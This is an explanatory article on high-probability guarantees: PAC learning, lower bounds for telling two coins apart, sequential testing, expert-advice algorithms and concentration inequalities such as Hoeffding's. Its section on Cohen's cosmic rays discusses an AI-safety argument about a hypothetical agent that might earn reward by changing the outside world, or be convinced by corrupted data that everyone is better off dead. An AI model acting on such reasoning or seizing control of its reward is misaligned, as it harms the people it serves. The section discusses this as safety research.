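# High-Probability Guarantees for Learners and the Risk of Being Misled by Improbable Outcomes

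## What does a learner get when it is promised success "with high probability"?

A high-probability guarantee is a mathematical statement that a method of drawing conclusions from chance outcomes will succeed, except with some small probability named in advance. Margins of error in opinion polls, confidence intervals in drug trials and many theorems about machine learning have this form. The exception is needed because anyone who examines part of a population, or watches a random process for a while, may see very unusual outcomes, and a method that responds sensibly to them will then reach a false conclusion. The guarantee limits how often this can happen but does not rule it out.

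The statistician Jerzy Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) showed how to compute limits around an unknown quantity by a procedure that is right in a chosen share of cases, say 99 percent. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) brought a similar guarantee to computer science, for programs that learn to recognize a concept from examples. The reasoning in both applies to any learner, meaning any rule, person or machine that turns a sequence of observed outcomes into conclusions or actions.

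### Two coins and ten heads

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, and a learner must say which after watching some tosses. The learner assumes that these are the only two possibilities, that the tosses do not influence one another, and that the coin stays the same throughout. Assumptions like these about how outcomes arise make up the model, and a guarantee holds only under the model in which it was proved.

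The usual way to weigh the tosses is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Each head multiplies the ratio in favor of the 0.6 coin by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. A head and a tail therefore cancel, so if heads lead tails by k, the ratio is 1.5 to the power k. The natural rule is to answer "0.6" when heads are ahead and "0.4" when tails are ahead.

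Suppose the learner has the 0.4 coin, and the first ten tosses all come up heads. The probability of this is 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 9,500. With the 0.6 coin it would be 0.6¹⁰, about 1 in 165, so the likelihood ratio is about 58 in favor of the wrong coin. That is above both thresholds in a convention that *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) reports, where a ratio of 8 counts as "fairly strong" evidence and a ratio of 32 as "strong".

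The streak is misleading because ten heads is much more likely under the 0.6 coin. Rarity alone would not be enough, since every particular sequence of ten tosses is rare. Even the most likely one under the 0.4 coin, ten tails, has a probability of only 0.6 percent. The learner's answer of "0.6" is still reasonable. If someone picked the coin at random from a bag holding equal numbers of both kinds, about 58 of every 59 such streaks would come from 0.6 coins. The learner with the 0.4 coin is in the remaining case, but it cannot tell that its sample is unrepresentative. The Leipzig course notes *Learnability* (2024) make the same point with ten heads from a fair coin.

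A misleading sample is a set of outcomes, possible under the truth, that leads the learner to a wrong conclusion. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) uses a narrower term, "misleading evidence", to mean strong evidence for the incorrect hypothesis. That includes the ten heads but excludes six heads and four tails, where the likelihood ratio is only 2.25. Yet a learner that follows the majority is also wrong on six and four, and it meets such unremarkable samples far more often. Under the 0.4 coin, ten tosses give six or more heads about 17 percent of the time, and the streak of ten accounts for less than a thousandth of those cases.

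Whether a sample misleads also depends on the learner. A learner that always answers "0.4" is never wrong about the 0.4 coin but always wrong about the other, so a useful guarantee must hold whichever coin is tossed. The guarantee includes a failure probability, δ (delta), which is an upper limit on the chance that the learner does worse than promised. With either coin, the majority rule has about a 25 percent chance of giving a wrong answer after 11 tosses and about a 2 percent chance after 101. It therefore satisfies a guarantee with δ = 0.05 at 101 tosses but not at 11.

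### "Probably" and "approximately"

The coin question has two possible answers, so the learner is either right or wrong, but most questions also allow answers that are nearly right. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, describe a Californian who has moved to Colorado and wants to learn which temperatures the locals call "nice". The locals call a temperature nice if it lies in the interval from c to d degrees. The newcomer hears their verdict on a number of days and adopts the narrowest interval, from a to b, that contains every temperature they called nice. This interval lies inside the true one, so the newcomer's mistakes all fall between c and a or between b and d.

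Some gap will nearly always remain, even without bad luck, because a limited number of days is unlikely to include temperatures right at the boundary. The gap does little harm if temperatures in it seldom occur. A gap that covers many days of the year can remain only if every observed day happened to fall outside it, which becomes less likely as the number of observed days grows.

The criterion that grew out of Valiant's paper has one parameter for each of these. Accuracy, written ε (epsilon), is how large an error still counts as success; δ is the failure probability, as with the coins. Let f be the true rule and D the probability distribution from which cases come, which the learner does not know. The error of a learner's rule h is the probability that h gives the wrong answer on a fresh case:

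error(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ f(x) ], with x drawn from D.

The learner sees a sample S of m cases, drawn independently from the same D, each with its correct answer, and settles on a rule h. The learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if

Pr[ error(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases. This guarantee nests one probability inside another: the inner one is the chance that the rule is wrong on the next case, and the outer one is taken over the sample from which the learner learned.

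Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the criterion needs both "probably" and "approximately". "Approximately" allows for very rare "corner cases", which a learner could rule out only by seeing practically everything. "Probably" allows for bad "luck of the draw", in which the sample is unrepresentative. In an extreme example from Shafer (2021), in *Probably Approximately Correct*, all m draws could be the same case, so a large sample would carry no more information than a single example.

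Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If many learners each drew their own sample, about 99 in 100 or more would end up with a rule that errs on at most a tenth of cases. The 99 percent confidence refers to the share of learners who get such a rule, not the share of answers that are right. The guarantee sets no limit on the other learners' error rates. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) gives an example of how high those rates can be. A visitor to an island where 70 percent of the papayas are tasty happens to taste only bad ones, concludes that no papaya is tasty, and is wrong about 70 percent of them. If the visitor tastes ten papayas, the chance that all are bad is about 1 in 170,000.

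Under the full definition, a class of possible rules is PAC learnable if a single learner meets the criterion for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every true rule in the class and every distribution D. The number of examples may grow as ε and δ shrink, but it may not depend on the true rule or on D, since the learner is given neither. Valiant also required that the computation finish in a feasible time, which was much of the point of his paper. His original version used one parameter, h, in place of ε and δ. With h = 100, the learner had to produce, with probability at least 99 percent, a rule that missed at most 1 percent of the cases that fit the concept and gave no false alarms. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later authors adopted them.

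### Four strengths of promise

A promise of success with high probability is weaker than some promises a learner might hope for. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) reviews the idea that methods of inference should be judged by whether they reach the truth, and argues that a method should meet the highest standard its problem allows. For some problems, that standard involves no probability. Suppose a learner must decide whether all ravens are black, and would eventually see a raven of another color if there were one. A learner that answers "yes" until it sees such a raven, and "no" from then on, reaches the truth on every possible sequence of observations, though nobody can say in advance how many ravens it will need to see.

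With the two coins, a learner cannot be promised success on *every* sequence, because either coin can produce any finite run of tosses. No such run can rule out either coin, whereas a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black".

The next best promise is that the learner will reach the truth *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. The majority rule meets this standard. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) states the underlying theorem that, as observations accumulate, the likelihood ratio in favor of a false hypothesis over the true one goes to zero almost surely. If the learner who saw ten heads keeps tossing the 0.4 coin, the lead of heads over tails shrinks by an average of 0.2 per toss, so it takes about fifty more tosses, on average, to disappear. An almost sure guarantee still allows the learner to fail on some sequences. The 0.4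 coin could in principle land heads forever, although that sequence has probability zero, as does every other individual infinite sequence, including the one that actually occurs.

An almost sure guarantee also sets no deadline, because the waiting time differs from one sequence to another and has no upper limit. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) contrasts it with a stricter notion, almost-uniform convergence. Under this notion, one can exclude a set of sequences whose total probability is as small as one likes, and all the others share a common deadline for each chosen degree of closeness to the truth. The two notions coincide under the standard axioms of probability, by Egorov's theorem. So for the coins a deadline exists for every δ, but the almost sure guarantee doesn't specify it.

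A promise of success *with probability at least 1 − δ by a stated time* specifies when the guarantee applies. The majority rule at 101 tosses, with δ = 0.05, carries such a promise, and a person who has to decide next week can use it. The promise covers the verdict at toss 101 but doesn't cover the verdicts at all later tosses taken together, which matters to a learner that keeps looking.

A guarantee's strength depends heavily on whether the sample size is chosen before or after the truth is fixed. In 1878, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a standard for guessing the proportion of white balls in an urn. Lin reconstructs it as two concessions, from getting the exact truth to "highly probably" getting it, and then to highly probably getting close. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning made the same two concessions about a century later. But Peirce's standard requires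 only that, for each possible proportion, some sample size be large enough. The learner does not know the proportion, so it may not know when it has reached that size. Valiant's criterion for PAC learning requires a single sample size that is large enough for every rule in the class.

The last kind of promise holds *on average*. It limits the average error over all the samples the learner might have drawn, rather than the chance of a large error. For the coins the two are equivalent, because if a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, the average error is the probability of being wrong. They differ when errors vary in size. An average error of 1 percent is compatible with an error of 50 percent on one sample in fifty and none on the rest. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) point out that a bound on the average does not show how far a particular result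 may stray from it, so they recommend adding a high-probability bound. A high-probability bound also limits the average if errors cannot exceed 1, since an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ implies an average error of at most ε + δ.

### A probability that belongs to the procedure

The coin's bias is fixed, and only the sample of tosses is random. A failure probability of 2 percent at 101 tosses is therefore a property of the rule "toss 101 times and go with the majority", and it holds before the first toss.

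*Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* is very firm on this. Neyman's statistician performs the experiment, computes the two limits, and states that the unknown quantity lies between them. The justification is that someone who always works in this way will be right in about 99 percent of cases. The cases need not resemble one another: the statistician may face a thousand different problems with a thousand different unknowns, and the frequency of correct statements still approaches 99 percent, so long as each model is right. Neyman then supposes that the sample is in and that the limits have come out as 1 and 2. Is there now a 99 percent probability that the quantity lies between 1 and 2? "The answer is obviously in the negative", Neyman writes, since the quantity is a constant and either lies there or does not. (Not every frequentist accepts this; Lee (2026) defends keeping the 99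 percent as a forecast after the data are in.)

In the coin example, the failure probability is fixed before the tosses, so it does not reflect how strong the learner's evidence turns out to be. If 101 tosses give 51 heads and 50 tails, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which is hardly any evidence. If they give 70 heads and 31 tails, the ratio is more than a million. The majority rule outputs "0.6" in both cases, with the same failure probability of about 2 percent.

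## Why can the chance of being misled not be brought to zero?

For the two coins, the majority rule errs less often as the number of tosses grows, but no rule that answers after finitely many tosses can eliminate the risk of error.

Either coin can produce any finite sequence of heads and tails, because the sequence's probability is a product of 0.4s and 0.6s, which is never zero. Any learner that ever gives a verdict names one of the coins after some finite sequence s. The other coin can also produce s, and whenever it does, the learner is wrong.

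A learner cannot avoid this risk by choosing its answer at random. After seeing s, it still gives at least one of the two answers with positive probability, and that answer is wrong for one of the coins.

The argument depends on the sequence being finite. The share of heads in an infinite sequence would almost surely identify the coin, but the learner has to answer after finitely many tosses.

### How small the chance can be

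A positive chance of error may still be too small to matter, so we need to know how small a learner can make it. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence x under the 0.4 coin and Q(x) its probability under the 0.6 coin. Answering "0.6" on x adds P(x) to the learner's chance of error with the 0.4 coin, and answering "0.4" adds Q(x) to its chance of error with the 0.6 coin. The two chances of error therefore add up to at least the sum, over all sequences, of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). For 11 tosses that sum is about 0.49, so the larger of the two chances is at least half of it, or about 25 percent. The majority rule's chance of error is exactly half that sum with either coin, so no rule has a lower worst-case chance of error at 11 tosses.

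Adding up thousands of sequences gives little idea of how the limit changes with the number of tosses or with the coins. For that one needs a measure of how quickly the outcomes separate the hypotheses. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln[ P(x)/Q(x) ],

which is the average, when P is true, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favor of P. A toss of the 0.4 coin lands tails with probability 0.6, which raises this logarithm by 0.405, and heads with probability 0.4, which lowers it by 0.405, so the average gain is 0.081. Independent tosses add up, and n tosses have a divergence of 0.081n. Koehler (2026), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, explains the same quantity through data compression: it is the extra length, per symbol, of messages that come from P when the sender uses a code designed for Q. KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) usually differ, though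 for these two coins they are equal.

An inequality that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces to papers by Bretagnolle and Huber from 1978 and 1979 connects the divergence to the chance of error. For any event A,

P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q)).

Let A be the event that the learner answers "0.6". The left side is then the sum of its two chances of error. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, gives a proof in a few steps:

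1. The sum of the two errors is at least Σ min(P, Q), as above.
2. The smaller of P and Q times the larger is just PQ, and the larger values sum to at most 2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives (Σ √(PQ))² ≤ 2 Σ min(P, Q).
3. Σ √(PQ) is the average of √(Q/P) when P is true. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so this is at least exp(−½ KL(P, Q)).
4. Squaring and halving gives the right side of the inequality.

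Suppose now that a learner must answer after n independent tosses and wants a failure probability of at most δ with either coin. Its two errors sum to at most 2δ, so 2δ ≥ ½ exp(−n·KL), where KL is now the divergence of a single toss. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/4δ) / KL.

With KL = 0.081 and δ = one in a million, the learner needs at least 154 tosses, no matter what method it uses. Each tenfold cut in δ raises this minimum by about 28 tosses, and reaching δ = 0 would take infinitely many. The minimum rises much faster as the hypotheses get closer together. Telling a 0.51 coin from a 0.49 coin with the same δ takes at least 15,500 tosses.

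The more familiar Pinsker inequality bounds the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A), over all events A, by √(KL/2). *Multi-arm bandits* (Chi, 2023) uses it to study how to tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one, and correctly finds that the number of tosses must grow with the inverse square of the bias. But for the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, the resulting lower bound never exceeds 25 tosses, however small δ is, so it does not show that greater certainty requires more tosses.

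The Bretagnolle–Huber minimum of 154 tosses is too low, since the majority rule needs about 550 to reach an error chance of one in a million and no rule can do it in fewer. *Information tools for analyzing tests* (Garivier, 2023) shows that for very small δ this minimum falls short by a factor of about four. The majority rule errs when the 0.4 coin lands heads in just over half the tosses, as a fair coin might, rather than in 60% of them. The divergence between a fair coin and the 0.4 coin is 0.0204 per toss, a quarter of the 0.081 between the 0.6 and 0.4 coins.

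The logarithm of 1/δ remains after these refinements. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) restates an older result that the necessary number of observations is, up to constant factors, ln(1/δ) divided by the square of the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) proves upper and lower limits that, for small δ, are within a factor of four of each other. Greater certainty therefore requires only moderately more observations, and learners can come close to this minimum, as the next section explains.

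Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the risk either. Suppose a learner has to estimate a coin's probability of heads, and any estimate less than 0.1 from the truth counts as success. We could use this learner to tell the two coins apart by choosing whichever of 0.4 and 0.6 is nearer to its estimate. Every successful estimate identifies the right coin, so the learner needs at least as many tosses as the best test. Rogers uses this reduction for average errors. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, apply it to the smallest error that some learner can keep to with probability 1 − δ whatever the truth, which they call the minimax quantile. They calculate this quantile, up to constant factors, for problems from estimating averages to fitting curves. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026)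 extends the method to learners whose choices affect which data they receive.

### Decisive outcomes and learners that wait

The argument depends on both coins being able to produce every sequence, which is not true of many pairs of hypotheses. If a coin is either fair or two-headed, a single tail rules out the two-headed coin, but ten heads rule out neither. A learner that concludes from ten heads that the coin is two-headed will be wrong about a fair coin once in 1,024 trials on average, while one that doesn't will never recognize a two-headed coin after ten tosses.

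The divergence also depends on the order of the hypotheses. KL(fair, two-headed) is infinite because a fair coin can land tails, which is impossible for a two-headed coin, while KL(two-headed, fair) is only ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss. Bretagnolle and Huber's inequality holds in either order, so the finite divergence still gives a positive lower bound on the errors. In *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) study how to find the better of two options, such as two versions of a web page. They avoid decisive outcomes by assuming that the divergence between any two candidate distributions is positive and finite.

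Even when each hypothesis can be refuted, a deadline may leave some risk of error. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and white balls, another holds equal numbers of blue and white, and a learner draws from one of them, replacing the ball each time. A red ball proves that it is the first urn, and a blue ball proves that it is the second. If the learner must answer after ten draws, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that it will have seen only white balls, in which case it can only guess. If it can wait for the first colored ball, it will never answer wrongly. This takes two draws on average, but no fixed number of draws is certain to be enough.

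Waiting for more tosses cannot make a learner infallible about the two coins, because no outcome ever excludes either. A learner that requires certainty before it answers will never answer. But waiting for a fixed lead does save tosses. Suppose the learner stops only when heads or tails lead by 35. Every sequence that ends with heads 35 ahead is 1.5³⁵, or about 1.5 million, times as probable under the 0.6 coin as under the 0.4 coin. All such sequences together therefore have a probability of less than one in a million under the 0.4 coin. The learner reaches a lead of 35 after 175 tosses on average, whereas the majority rule needs about 550 when the number is fixed beforehand.

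That is close to the best possible. Garivier proves a minimum for the average number of tosses when the learner may stop at any time, and for these coins and this δ it is just over 170. The saving depends on what the learner already knows, though. Kaufmann and colleagues recall that Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, cuts the average sample by a factor of about four when the two options have normally distributed results and the learner knows both averages but not which option has which. They then show that this advantage disappears when the averages are unknown.

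### Promises that hold on every sequence

There are also guarantees that have no failure probability and hold on every sequence, however improbable. The halving algorithm has one of the simplest. On each round, 16 experts, who may be people or formulas, predict "yes" or "no". The learner sees their predictions, makes its own and then finds out the answer. One expert is never wrong, but the learner does not know which.

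The learner keeps a list of the experts who have made no mistakes and predicts with the majority of them. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the listed experts are wrong too, and the learner removes them. With 16 experts, the list shrinks to at most 8 after the first mistake, then to at most 4, 2 and 1. The last one left is the perfect expert, and from then on the learner is always right. The learner therefore makes at most four mistakes, or log₂ N with N experts, and the argument does not use probability.

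In general, no learner can guarantee fewer than four mistakes. If the 16 experts cover all 16 patterns of answers over four rounds, an opponent can contradict the learner in every round and still leave one expert who was always right. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) states Nick Littlestone's general result that the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee equals what is now called the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of rounds in a row in which an opponent can use the experts' disagreements to force a mistake in this way.

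The halving algorithm avoids the impossibility argument because it does not have to identify the perfect expert. Two experts may remain on the list, agree for a thousand rounds and then differ, so the learner cannot always tell whether its mistakes are over. The mistake bound also does not guarantee accuracy on new cases. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a similar algorithm for a learner that studies correct answers to questions, with a mistake bound that grows as the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for what counts as correct. The paper has to assume that the questions are a random sample to turn this bound into a guarantee about accuracy on future questions. The necessary sample size then includes a term proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

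*Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes that a perfect expert is often unrealistic. Without one, the halving algorithm may eliminate every expert. The usual remedy is to require only that the learner do almost as well as the best expert on the sequence that actually occurs. The learner's regret is how many more mistakes it makes than that expert.

A learner whose predictions follow a fixed rule cannot keep this regret small. Suppose one expert always says "yes", another always says "no", and an opponent who knows the rule makes every prediction the learner makes wrong. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while one of the experts has made at most T/2. The learner can protect itself by choosing partly at random, so that the opponent can't anticipate its choices.

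The exponentially weighted forecaster gives every expert a starting weight of 1 and multiplies an expert's weight by exp(−η) each time that expert makes a mistake, where η is a positive number called the learning rate. On each round, the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and repeats that expert's prediction. If η is infinite, one mistake reduces an expert's weight to zero, and *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) notes that this is equivalent to how the halving algorithm discards experts.

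The proof compares two limits on the total weight. Let L be the learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds and L* the best expert's actual number. The best expert's own weight ends at exp(−ηL*), so the total cannot be lower than that. But the total falls in every round in which the learner was likely to err, and it ends at no more than N exp(−ηL + η²T/8). Comparing the two gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

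and the best choice of η, √(8 ln N / T), makes the right side equal to √(T ln N / 2). With 16 experts and 1,000 rounds this is about 37. If the best expert errs 200 times, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 237, whatever the sequence. Over 100,000 rounds the allowance is 372, which is less than half a percent of the rounds.

This guarantee still depends on chance. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) takes the expectation only over the learner's own random choices and assumes nothing about how the sequence arises. A learner can therefore exceed the bound if its own draws are unlucky. It can avoid this risk if it is allowed to announce a number between 0 and 1 instead of "yes" or "no", and if its loss is the distance between that number and the outcome. It then announces the weighted average of the experts' predictions, draws nothing at random,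 and meets the bound on every sequence.

A learner that aims only for low regret gives up any claim to the truth. Suppose the 0.4 coin lands heads ten times, and the two experts are "always heads" and "always tails". The forecaster will by then lean toward heads, and its regret will be low because "always heads" was the better expert on those ten tosses. Regret is measured only against the tosses that occurred, so the guarantee doesn't depend on their being representative. But low regret doesn't show which coin it is or what the next ten tosses will be, and if every expert is poor, the learner may be just as poor and still meet its guarantee. Counting mistakes also treats them all alike, so a limit of four mistakes doesn't rule out a fatal one.

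### Cohen's cosmic rays

In a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen applied the impossibility argument to fatal mistakes. He had just proved a result about a hypothetical AI agent that earns reward from a human operator in a closed room. The published version, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), concerns the agent's model of how its reward comes about. Roughly, the model is "benign" if it includes no way for the agent to earn reward by changing the outside world. By the theorem, the probability that the model is benign at all times after some point approaches one as the agent's penalty on memory-intensive models becomes more extreme.

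A guarantee that holds only "after some point" does not cover the time before it, and Cohen would have preferred an agent that is safe for its entire lifetime. The post argues that even a very good design cannot guarantee this with probability one. Suppose an agent knows exactly what counts as evidence of what humans want. It can presumably come to believe almost anything about human wishes, depending on what it observes, so some finite set of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. The world may never supply those observations, but cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and with some positive probability they will flip precisely the bits that make the agent's records contain them.

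The argument about the coins applies here too, because cosmic rays make every finite sequence possible. They also remove the exception for decisive outcomes. A red ball proves that the urn is the first one only if the learner's record of the ball is reliable. If chance can corrupt that record, it is at most strong evidence.

Cohen was not very worried about the rays themselves and called them "a risk I'm willing to take". According to the post, the share of flipped bits settles at a very low rate in the long run, which a competent learner should be able to handle, so the agent is presumably still safe asymptotically. The post ends with the question of whether designers can aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

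One commenter objected to the title. If the agent really does understand the evidence, a "PAC-type bound" should be available, under which the agent is within ε of the best possible behavior by time T, with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ shrinks as T grows. The commenter doubted that this would work in fully general environments, but thought it probably would in Markov decision processes, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. (Another pointed to learners that ask an advisor for help when unsure, for which such bounds already existed.)

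The objection is right about the logic. Cosmic rays rule out a failure probability of exactly zero, but they allow any positive probability, however small. If the fatal corruption needed a thousand particular bits to flip, each independently with a chance of one in a million, its probability would be 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Still, the commenter's bound would not provide what Cohen asks for in the post. A guarantee about the agent's behavior by time T does not cover what it does before T, and safety over a whole lifetime would require bounding the chance that anything ever goes wrong.

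Some of the disagreement came from the post's original statement that the agent "is not safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1". This can mean that the agent is certain to become unsafe, so that Pr(safe) = 0, or only that its safety is not certain, so that Pr(safe) < 1. The majority rule at 101 tosses is right about 98 percent of the time, so it fits the second description, not the first. Cohen confirmed the second meaning and edited the sentence.

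A commenter who took the first reading replied that a possible event can have probability zero, which is true of a continuous range, where a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 1. It does not apply to a finite set of bits that each have a positive chance of flipping. The commenter's better point was that an agent with more data would plausibly need more contrary data to change its mind. For an agent that runs forever, this determines whether the two readings remain different. If the chance of a fatal corruption were the same every year, independent of earlier years, the agent would almost surely suffer one eventually, and Pr(safe) would be zero. If the chance instead halved every year, the total chance over all time would be at most twice the chance in the first year.

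## How is the chance of being misled calculated and kept small?

When a learner knows each coin's exact chance of heads, a computer can find the majority rule's chance of error by adding up the probabilities of all the results where the rule gives the wrong answer. Few learners know that much. A pollster does not know how opinion divides, and a doctor running a trial does not know how much patients' responses vary. They need an upper limit on the chance of a misleading sample, derived from weaker assumptions, such as that every outcome lies between 0 and 1. Such limits come from a short chain of probability inequalities, each built on the one before.

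### From averages to probabilities

Suppose the average income in a town is $40,000 and nobody has a negative income. At most a tenth of the residents can then earn $400,000 or more, since a larger share would push the average above $40,000 even if everyone else earned nothing. Markov's inequality is the general form of this argument. If X is never negative and has average E[X], then for any positive t

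Pr[ X ≥ t ] ≤ E[X] / t.

With the 0.4 coin, the share of heads is 0.4 on average, and the majority rule can err only if the share reaches 0.5. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explain that more tosses do not lower this bound, because the average share stays the same.

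Chebyshev's inequality does improve. It applies Markov's inequality to the squared distance between X and its average, which is never negative either. The average of that squared distance is the variance, so

Pr[ |X − E[X]| ≥ t ] ≤ variance / t².

One toss of the 0.4 coin has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variances of independent tosses add, so the share of heads in n tosses has a variance of 0.24/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the share is off by 0.1 or more is at most (0.24/n)/0.01, or 24/n. At 101 tosses this bound is 24 percent, while the true chance of error is about 2 percent. To guarantee a failure probability of one in a million with this bound, we need 24 million tosses, though about 550 are enough.

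The inequality gives such a loose bound here because it assumes only that the variance is finite and the tosses are pairwise uncorrelated. Under those assumptions alone, large deviations can be far more common than they are for independent tosses.

### The exponential step and Hoeffding's inequality

Full independence allows a much better limit, which comes from applying Markov's inequality to a score that grows exponentially with the lead of heads over tails. The score starts at 1, and the learner multiplies it by √1.5 (about 1.225) for every head and divides it by the same number for every tail. The score is at least 1 whenever there are at least as many heads as tails.

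Each toss of the 0.4 coin multiplies the score by an average of 0.4 × 1.225 + 0.6/1.225 = 0.9798. Because the tosses are independent, these averages multiply, so the average score after n tosses is 0.9798ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the score is at least 1 is at most 0.9798ⁿ, which is 13 percent at 101 tosses and one in a million at 677. Doubling the number of tosses squares this limit, whereas it only halves Chebyshev's.

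The factor √1.5 suits these two coins and no others. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, gave limits that depend on little more than the range of each outcome. If n independent outcomes all lie between 0 and 1, and μ is the expected value of their average, then

Pr[ sample average ≥ μ + ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the same limit holds for averages that are too low. The proof has the same form as the one for the coins:

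1. Subtract from each outcome its own expected value and call the result Z. The score is now exp(λ times the sum of the Zs), for some positive λ.
2. The average of exp(λZ) is at most exp(λ²/8). The exponential curve bends upward, so for a given expected value the average is greatest when the outcome takes only the values 0 and 1, like a coin. For any coin, the logarithm of the average has value 0 and slope 0 at λ = 0, and its second derivative never exceeds 1/4, so it cannot exceed λ²/8.
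3. Independence lets the averages multiply, and the average score is at most exp(nλ²/8).
4. If the sample average is too high by ε or more, the score is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε).
5. The best choice, λ = 4ε, turns this into exp(−2nε²). It doesn't depend on the data, so the learner can fix it before the first toss.

The majority rule errs only if the share of heads is off by at least 0.1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to exp(−0.02n). This guarantees δ = 0.05 at 150 tosses, though 67 are really enough, and one in a million at 691. The coin-specific score needed 677 tosses for one in a million, so knowing only the range adds just 14. Most of the remaining gap between the guaranteed number of tosses and the number really needed comes from using Markov's inequality in step 4. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's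 inequalities*, recounts that nobody improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when the mathematician Michel Talagrand added some missing factors.

The outcomes do not need to have the same distribution. The limit would still hold with a different coin for every toss, as long as each coin's probability of heads were at most 0.4. Independence matters far more. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once and writes down the result a thousand times. Each entry has a 0.5 probability of being heads, but the share of heads is either 0 or 1, so it always differs from the true probability by 0.5.

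Samples are often dependent because they are drawn without replacement, as when a pollster never calls the same person twice. Each call changes the mix of people who remain, but Hoeffding proved that the limit for independent samples still holds. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains that if the people called so far lean too far one way, those who remain lean the other way and tend to pull the average back.

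Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when outcomes rarely vary, because it uses only their range. Suppose a factory tests 10,000 parts and the true defect rate is about one in a thousand. With δ = 0.01, the inequality allows for an observed rate up to 1.5 percentage points below the true one, which is fifteen times the true rate. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which reduces the allowance to about 0.11 points. To apply it, the factory must know an upper limit on the variance or estimate one from the same sample. Estimating the limit makes the allowance slightly larger.

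### Why confidence is cheap and accuracy expensive

Solving exp(−2nε²) ≤ δ for the number of outcomes gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

The table applies this to the majority rule. If the two coins land heads with probability 0.49 and 0.51, the rule can make an error when the share of heads differs from the coin's true probability by only 0.01.

| Failure probability δ | 0.4 or 0.6 coin, by Chebyshev | 0.4 or 0.6 coin, by Hoeffding | 0.49 or 0.51 coin, by Hoeffding |
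|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 480 | 150 | 14,979 |
| One in a million | 24 million | 691 | 69,078 |
| One in a billion | 24 billion | 1,037 | 103,617 |

Reducing the chance of being misled from one in a million to one in a billion takes only 50% more tosses, whereas reducing the difference between the coins' chances of heads to a tenth means that a hundred times as many tosses are needed to tell them apart.

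Improving accuracy takes more data than improving confidence because the typical error of an average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. Deviations of several times the typical error are very rare, and their probability falls faster and faster as they get larger. A modest increase in n turns a deviation of three typical errors into one of four, which is about forty times less likely for a sum of many independent tosses. The lower bounds on the sample size needed to tell coins apart have the same logarithm and inverse square.

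### Dividing a failure budget

So far the learner could go wrong in only one way. Most learners can go wrong in many ways, and the standard tool for combining them is the union bound. For any events A₁, …, Aₖ,

Pr[ A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₖ ] ≤ Pr[A₁] + Pr[A₂] + … + Pr[Aₖ].

The sum counts outcomes that belong to several events more than once, so it is never smaller than the true probability. The bound is easy to use because the events don't have to be independent.

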